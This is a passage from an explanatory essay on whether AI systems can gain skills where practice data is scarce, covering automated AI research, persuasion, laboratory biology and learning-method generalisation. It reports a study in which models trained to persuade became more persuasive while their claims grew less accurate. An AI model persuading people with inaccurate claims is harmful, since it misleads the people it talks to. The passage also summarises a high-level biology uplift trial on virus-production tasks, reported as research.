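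AI research fits the argument nearly as well. Most of the work is programming, which offers plenty of practice, and Forethought points out that AI companies can watch their own models doing research and correct whatever goes wrong. A thousand agents can each test an idea on a tiny model, but not at full scale, because one large training run may occupy a company's best computers for months. Forethought also notes that there is much less data showing good research judgement, such as choosing which experiments to run, than there is code.

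Automatic scores can overstate how good the work is. Reed cites a finding about SWE-bench, a test in which models repair real software. The software's maintainers would have rejected almost half of the repairs that the automatic grader accepted. Models have improved since then, but the finding shows that a task can be easy to score even when the score misses some of what people want.

Forecasts go well beyond such measurements. In his newsletter *Import AI 455*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) expects AI systems to take over AI research from end to end, with about a 60 per cent chance of this happening by the end of 2028. This is an informed opinion from someone whose company is trying to automate AI research.

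Persuasion is harder to practise because every attempt needs someone to persuade, but practice is still possible on a large scale. In a study published in *Science* in December 2025, AISI researchers and their colleagues had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain and compared the participants' opinions before and after. Training models specifically to persuade increased their effect by up to 51 per cent, much more than tailoring arguments to each person did. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

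So practice improves persuasion, and what a model learns from thousands of strangers works on other strangers. But a short conversation in a paid study is much simpler than a political campaign, where a campaigner has to get people's attention before persuading them and opponents answer back. A model could learn to change minds in conversation without learning to win elections, which is Patel's example of a skill that can't be rehearsed.

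The argument that sharing makes up for slow learning is weakest in laboratory biology. Cells take days to grow however fast the computer is, every attempt uses up materials, and much of the skill is manual. A model given every published protocol can still lack the practice it needs to tell why a culture has died.

A model without laboratory skill could still be dangerous in this field if it could teach people who lack that skill. Researchers tested this in a randomised trial of 153 novices in the summer of 2025 and published the results in 2026. The novices attempted tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus from its genetic material. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading language models. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 per cent) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). With so few completions,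 the trial could not have detected a moderate difference in either direction. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 68.8 per cent of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, but even this difference could have been chance.

We would expect this result if models pass on laboratory skill mainly through words. Advice from a model is better than an article in one respect, because the novice can describe what went wrong and ask again, as Collins's laser builders did by telephone. The trial is weak evidence about what models of late 2026 could teach, because it used models from mid-2025, which were much less capable.

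### Whether automated research could find a better learner

Where practice is scarce, machines may need to learn as efficiently as people do. According to Patel, AI companies plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers work out how to make machines learn that efficiently. The plan doesn't require the first automated researchers to learn efficiently themselves, because data are plentiful in AI research.

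Forethought argues that the plan will probably work because learning methods generalise well, even though trained networks don't. A network that has learned chess can't play Go, but the method behind DeepMind's AlphaZero produced networks that mastered each game. The transformer was first developed for text but also works for images, sound and robots. The human brain evolved among hunters on the savannah, yet it can learn string theory. Automated researchers could therefore develop a method on some digital tasks, test it on other digital tasks and a few real-world ones, and repeat until it worked everywhere.

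AlphaZero played tens of millions of games against itself to learn chess and about as many to learn Go, and transformers need a great deal of data for images as well as text. Both show that a method can work in a new field, but only the brain shows that it can do so with little data.

Forethought thinks gathering the data would be quick if automated researchers found such a method. A thousand people in one occupation could record their screens and wear cameras, and in four months they would record 300 years of experience. For ordinary jobs that is roughly 670,000 working hours, fewer than the millions of hours of robot demonstrations that Patel says have proved insufficient. The estimate therefore depends entirely on finding the better learning method first. If one were found, Forethought guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year.

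It predicts that automated AI research will run into a "paradigm tax." Current models understand transformers because people have written millions of articles and tutorials about them and programs that use them. If an automated researcher invents a replacement, no such text will exist for it. The inventor can write a paper for its successors to train on, but a slow learner gets little from one paper. AI systems could therefore match people at today's kind of research and fall behind again as soon as they move to a new paradigm.

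A company can teach its models a new technique by having them write many explanations and examples of it, though text written by models often teaches less well than text by people. Forethought concludes that this extra work will slow progress without stopping it from accelerating. For example, if four successive advances would have taken 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and the extra work makes each one 50 per cent longer, they take 18, 9, 4.5 and 2.25 months. Each advance after the first still takes half as long as the one before.

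This result requires the tax to stay constant. If the tax started at zero and then made the second advance take twice as long as it otherwise would, the third four times as long and the fourth eight times as long, every advance would take 12 months. Forethought expects a constant tax because every new technique starts with no human writing about it, so later techniques can't start with less. That is plausible, but later techniques may be harder to explain, or may build on earlier ones that the models only partly understand.

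Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of this phase. It is less confident about the preceding step. If reinforcement learning continues to generalise poorly, companies may first have to collect data on most parts of AI research, which could significantly delay automating it.

Reed thinks the plan fails for most skills, however good the researchers are, because even a method that needs a thousand times less data is no help where the relevant data don't exist. He also doubts that researchers working only inside a data centre could tell a good learning method from a bad one, since they would judge it by tests. His title refers to Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. A system could improve for a year on a test of political skill and still lose an election. He thinks AI will gain abilities of this kind only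 by being put to work in the world, which will be slow and expensive.

Both sides appeal to evolution. Forethought points out that the brain's way of learning works for far more than hunting. Reed answers that evolution found this way of learning by testing people on a wide range of real problems, which a data centre lacks. To partly settle this, researchers could develop a learning method using only programming and mathematics, then count how many examples it needs to learn something unlike either, such as specialised accounting software or an old government computer system (both Forethought's suggestions). If it needed few, that would be good evidence that learning methods transfer between digital tasks, though managing a company would still be a further step.

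Reed accepts that programming is an exception to his argument, because AI companies use their own models for it. Much of the work in cyber-attacks and AI research is programming, so a developer could make a model highly skilled at both without waiting for the rest of the economy to adopt it.
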